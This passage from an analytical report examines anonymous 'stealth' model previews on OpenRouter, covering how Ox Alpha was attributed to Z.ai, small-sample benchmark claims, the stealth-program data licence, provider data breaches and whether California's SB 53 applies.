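How much the match should have changed people's minds depends on how likely it was under each explanation. Another company could have built on one of Z.ai's open-weight models and kept its tokenizer. Companies do build on each other's models. For example, Bruckner's census includes Cogito v2.1, which its maker trained from a DeepSeek model. So there are at least three possibilities to compare.

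All percentages in this table are illustrative. The update multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the clue if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Who made Ox Alpha? | Starting probability | Chance of an 11-of-11 match | Probability after the match | Chance of Z.ai's error message | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 20% | 90% | 91% | 80% | 99% |
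| Another company building on GLM | 2% | 90% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| A company with an unrelated tokenizer | 78% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | Below 0.01% |

The 0.1% has some basis in Chen's results. Among the unrelated pairs Chen used to set the passing score, the most similar agreed on 53% of texts. If each of 11 probes had a 53% chance of matching by coincidence, all 11 would match about once in a thousand tries. (This treats the probes as independent, which they probably aren't.)

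The tokenizer match raises the probability that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM family from 22% to more than 99%. It doesn't help distinguish Z.ai from another company using the same tokenizer, so the odds between those two stay at 10 to 1 in Z.ai's favor. Z.ai ends up at 91% only because another company building on GLM seemed unlikely to begin with. The error message raises the odds to 80 to 1, because it comes from Z.ai's hosting and not from the tokenizer.

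The table probably overstates Z.ai's probability, because the 0.1% accounts for coincidence but not mistakes. The analysis that pointed to Microsoft also relied on the tokenizer, so somebody made an error unless MAI and GLM have very similar tokenizers. If the chance of someone reporting a perfect match for an unrelated tokenizer were 5%, Z.ai's probability after that clue would be 76% instead of 91%.

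Chen's study, which used a 30 August list of available models, supports CTGT's side of the dispute. It compares GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai had tested as Ox Alpha, with the older GLM-5.2. Their token counts differed by the same amount on every text.

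## What laboratories gain and what users give in return

A laboratory that previews a model on OpenRouter pays to run it for thousands of strangers, who often work out its name within days. In return, the laboratory may get user feedback, records of how people use the model, opinions not influenced by its brand, and publicity. The evidence that laboratories want or get these benefits is stronger for some benefits than for others.

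### Comments, records, blind opinions and publicity

OpenAI clearly wanted feedback. It offered OpenRouter the trial, according to Roo Code, and OpenRouter asked users for comments to help its partner "improve the model and shape what comes next". But there seems to be no documented case of a laboratory changing a model because of a stealth preview. Marks described Optimus Alpha as a revised Quasar Alpha, but this has not been confirmed. OpenRouter called Horizon Beta an improved Horizon Alpha without crediting users, and Beta appeared only two days after Alpha, which left little time to act on complaints.

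Records of use are probably more useful than comments, because most users never write any. If a model asked to fix a bug edits the wrong file and the developer sends the same request again, the model's maker can see the failure in its logs even if the developer never reports it. OpenRouter said it logged everything sent to Quasar Alpha partly to learn how people used the model. The logs could be large. Zhu noted that Horizon Alpha handled more than seven billion tokens in a day soon after it appeared. 极客公园 argues, plausibly, that such records also help a company decide what to charge and which customers to pursue, though no laboratory has said so.

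Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's co-founder, later said that OpenRouter and the team behind Quasar Alpha wanted to see how people would use and judge a model without knowing who had made it. 极客公园 reports his remark second-hand, but it is the best evidence that anyone wanted opinions unaffected by the brand. They only partly got them, because many users suspected OpenAI within days. The test was also less controlled than Arena's side-by-side votes, since OpenRouter's users knew they were trying a mystery model and that it was free.

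Laboratories get publicity. Several news outlets wrote about Ox Alpha before anyone knew that Z.ai had made it. 极客公园 concludes that anonymity is a form of marketing in the right channel. No laboratory has said that publicity was its aim, though Z.ai claimed credit for the model within a week.

Publicity may matter most to Chinese laboratories. 极客公园 argues that developers abroad know DeepSeek and Qwen fairly well, but have heard of many other Chinese companies without using their models. They might ignore a model launched under one of those other companies' names, yet click on a mysterious one that is free, has a long context window and works with agents.

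This probably explains some of the practice's appeal, but the effect of the hidden name is hard to separate from the effect of the price. A free GLM-5.3-Flash under Z.ai's own name might have done nearly as well. It would be more useful to know how many developers kept using the model once they knew who made it and had to pay.

### Independent tests

Users' tests of Quasar Alpha gave mixed results. On Aider's coding benchmark it placed in the middle of the leading group, about level with DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

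Quasar Alpha did better on NoLiMa, which tests whether a model can find a fact in a long text when the question uses different words, so that matching phrases doesn't help. For instance, the text might mention that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be which character has been to Paris. One user reported that Quasar Alpha scored 89.2% on texts of 8,000 tokens and 85.1% on texts of 16,000. GPT-4o scored 89.2% and 81.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61.7% and 45.7%. The user also checked that the set-up reproduced a small Llama model's known score, which makes the result more credible. But 16,000 tokens is less than 2% of Quasar Alpha's context window, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model handles the million-token texts that made it stand out.

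Another user asked models to improve a prompt over several rounds, showing them the score of each attempt. Quasar Alpha reached about 40 out of 100, compared with 38 for ChatGPT-4o and 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It needed an average of four retries to follow the first round's instructions.

Zhu gave Horizon Alpha an average of 7.5 out of 10 across five tasks, but the individual scores varied widely. The model got 9.5 for fixing a folder watcher, 8.5 on each of two other tasks, and 5.5 on both a data visualization and an unusual TypeScript problem. When Zhu ran one prompt five times, the ratings differed by only half a point. The choice of tasks therefore affected the average much more than random variation between runs did, and five tasks rated by one person are too few to rank models with similar scores.

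Ox Alpha had the most striking early score. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) reports that developer Ben Davis ran the model on 10 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Davis reported more than 80%, compared with 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that the sample was small. 极客公园 gives the result as about eight tasks out of ten.

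One way to see how small the sample was is to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. A common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. (This assumes one attempt per task. A score of 52% on ten tasks suggests that Davis averaged several attempts or gave partial credit. Repeated attempts reduce the luck within each task, but they don't make ten tasks more representative.)

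极客公园 reports that a later community test on a larger sample gave about 63%, but does not name the tester. The figure may come from Davis, who, according to Riley, then ran the full benchmark and found Ox Alpha roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort. Neither article gives the number of tasks. With 113 tasks, for example, the interval around 63% would be about 54% to 71%.

The two figures are compatible, because a model that solves 63% of such tasks in the long run would still solve at least eight in a set of ten about 22% of the time. However, the larger test undermines the claim that Ox Alpha was well ahead of its rivals.

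Ox Alpha did less well on INDUCTION, a test of abstract reasoning. 极客公园 reports that the researcher Serafim Batzoglou found that the model ranked behind GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro and only slightly ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash. He needed 551 requests to get 87 usable results because many requests returned empty responses or errors, and he could not tell whether the model or OpenRouter's connection to it caused the failures.

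### Selective reporting and usage totals

People are more likely to share a surprising score than a dull one. If five developers each tried a model with a true success rate of 63% on ten different tasks, there would be a 71% chance that at least one saw eight or more successes. That developer's post would be the most widely read, even if all five had tested honestly.

Laboratories can also choose which results to make public. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of Arena by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that a few companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. Stealth previews allow a similar choice, since a laboratory can claim a model that does well and say nothing about one that does badly. Healer Alpha and Owl Alpha have no confirmed maker, but there is no evidence that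 poor results are the reason.

Token totals are even less informative than small benchmarks about which model people prefer. In one 30-day count, OpenRouter had routed 15.5 trillion tokens to Ox Alpha, about 27 times the 570 billion routed to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released under its own name. Ox Alpha was free, while GLM-5.3 cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, so the gap does not necessarily mean that developers thought Ox Alpha was better.

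A worse model can also accumulate more tokens, because the total rises each time a request fails and the developer's program tries again. Batzoglou's hundreds of unusable requests may therefore have made Ox Alpha look more popular. Better measures would be how often developers choose a model over others at a similar price, or how many keep paying for it after the preview.

### The Stealth Program agreement

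Users give their data in exchange for this free access. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), updated on 14 September, describes free access in its payment section as given "in consideration for the provision of your User Content", meaning what users send and what the model returns. OpenRouter had added a reference to such an agreement to its general terms in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Terms of Service* (2026), a record of changes to those terms. The notice given to testers of Quasar Alpha more than a year earlier was much shorter.

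Users of stealth models give OpenRouter a permanent, irrevocable licence to store and use their content to run and improve its service. If the model's listing discloses training, OpenRouter may also pass the content to the stealth provider to train, evaluate and improve that model. The provider may not use the content for anything else or license it to others. The agreement does not limit how long the provider may keep it.

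OpenRouter may withhold the provider's name and origin from users, and it also hides users' identities from the provider. It replaces each identity with a hashed identifier, a code that does not itself show who the person is, and promises to forbid providers by contract from trying to identify users. But the provider still receives any personal details in the content users send, such as a programmer's name or a customer's address in a file of code, as OpenRouter acknowledges in its section on personal data.

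OpenRouter bans users from submitting health information, financial information and data about children under 13. Users must also guarantee that they have every permission needed to share what they send. An employee who uses a coding tool on a company's private code is therefore responsible for having the company's consent.

Two other bans could affect the people who test and identify stealth models. Users may not "reverse engineer" a model or try to obtain its source code, and they may not publish "confidential technical information" about its performance. Counting tokens is not an attempt to get source code, and a score that a user measures independently does not seem confidential. But OpenRouter does not define "confidential" in the agreement. It can also suspend a user's access if it suspects a breach or if the provider requests it, so a cautious tester might not publish a bad result.

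### Retention and training

The agreement leaves the question of training to each listing, and the terms have varied.

| Stealth model | Who kept prompts and answers | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | OpenRouter and the laboratory | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Horizon Beta | The maker | Yes |
| Sonoma Sky Alpha | The maker | Yes |
| Ox Alpha | The provider | No |

Someone kept the users' data in every case. OpenRouter gave Ox Alpha's users better terms than it had given Sonoma's, promising that the provider would not train on their prompts. However, a company that only stores prompts can still let its staff read them or lose them to a hacker. Training adds the risk that the finished model will repeat something from the data to a stranger.

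For Quasar Alpha, OpenRouter said the logs would help show where the model "can improve". That use could have included training, but users had no way to tell whether it did.

Ox Alpha's users also got conflicting information about data retention. OpenCode, which offered the same model, advertised zero retention, while OpenRouter said the provider kept everything. Both statements could be true if the provider handled requests from the two services differently, but developers could not check.

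### The privacy objection and the reply

Critics object mainly to the imbalance in information. 极客公园 points out that the maker and OpenRouter know who runs the model, where it runs and what they record, while users get a code name and a short description. Some developers on Reddit said this makes stealth models nearly useless to large companies, because a preview may end before the company approves the test.

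The maker's name can also matter legally. Riley notes that the US government put Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then called, on its Entity List in January 2025. US companies generally need a licence to export certain technology to organizations on that list. A company that checks its suppliers against the list could not check Ox Alpha's maker during most of the preview.

Nobody has to use a stealth model. OpenRouter tells people who do not want their content used for training to avoid these models, and it offers hundreds of others. That is a good answer to complaints about data use from someone testing a model on a toy project, but a weaker one when a programmer's files contain other people's information, because those people have not agreed to its use. It also doesn't fully answer the complaint about anonymity, because users cannot judge how far to trust a company they cannot identify, even if OpenRouter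 discloses that the company will keep their data.

### When stated policies fail

A stated policy protects users only if the provider follows it and keeps intruders out. Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November that the security company Dragos had found failures of both kinds that year.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net, 2026) describes a test in which researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, so if anyone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from. They found signs of breaches at at least three providers, none of which had noticed. At one, intruders took every test request sent during a few short periods and tried some of the keys within hours. At two others,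 the stolen requests included some marked "zero data retention", an instruction not to store them after processing.

OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) says the findings showed no breach of the company's own systems. It does not name the three providers or mention stealth models, so it is unclear whether any of the three had supplied one.

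MiniMax, which made the anonymous model Space Bunny Alpha, admitted on 24 November that its security system had extracted web addresses from some requests, stored them and visited some of them. The affected requests included some marked zero retention. MiniMax said it had switched the mechanism off where it had found it and had seen no sign that other content had leaked. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, still advised users of three of them, including M3.1 Flash, the model behind Space Bunny Alpha, to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. That advice concerned Atlas Cloud's own service, and there is no evidence that prompts from the preview leaked.

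Rašić (2026) concluded in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* that developers must vet each provider and tell OpenRouter to use only those they trust. Developers can't vet an anonymous provider, but they can change OpenRouter's data-collection setting from "allow" to "deny", which excludes providers that may store data and should therefore exclude stealth models like Ox Alpha.

### Safety documentation and California's SB 53

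OpenRouter published no safety test results in its announcement of Quasar Alpha or its listings for Horizon Beta, Sonoma Sky Alpha and Ox Alpha. Its agreement forbids using stealth models to develop weapons or write malware, but this rule gives users no information about how a model behaves. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

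California has since made some documentation compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

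Whether a stealth preview requires a report depends on how California's SB 53 defines "deploy" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition covers making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

A laboratory could argue that a stealth preview fits this exception, since OpenRouter offered Horizon and Sonoma "to gather feedback" and their makers logged the results for training. But anyone with an account can use a stealth model, and most users are trying to finish their own tasks. The exception fits a hired safety tester much more naturally than a free service open to millions of developers. Its wording does seem to refer to the developer's purpose in giving access, though, which supports the laboratory's argument. If the laboratory's main purpose were publicity, the exception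 would not apply.

If a preview counts as deployment, it would be hard to keep anonymous. By the day the stealth model appeared, the developer would have to publish a report on its own website that includes the model's release date, intended uses and the kinds of output it supports. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, but a report from OpenAI on the same day as a stealth model's release would be a strong clue to who made it.

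So far the question is mostly theoretical. OpenAI and xAI ran their 2025 previews before the law took effect, and the Chinese models of 2026 may be too small for the law to cover. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters, so Z.ai would have had to train it on more than 900 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Developers of comparable models typically use tens of trillions.
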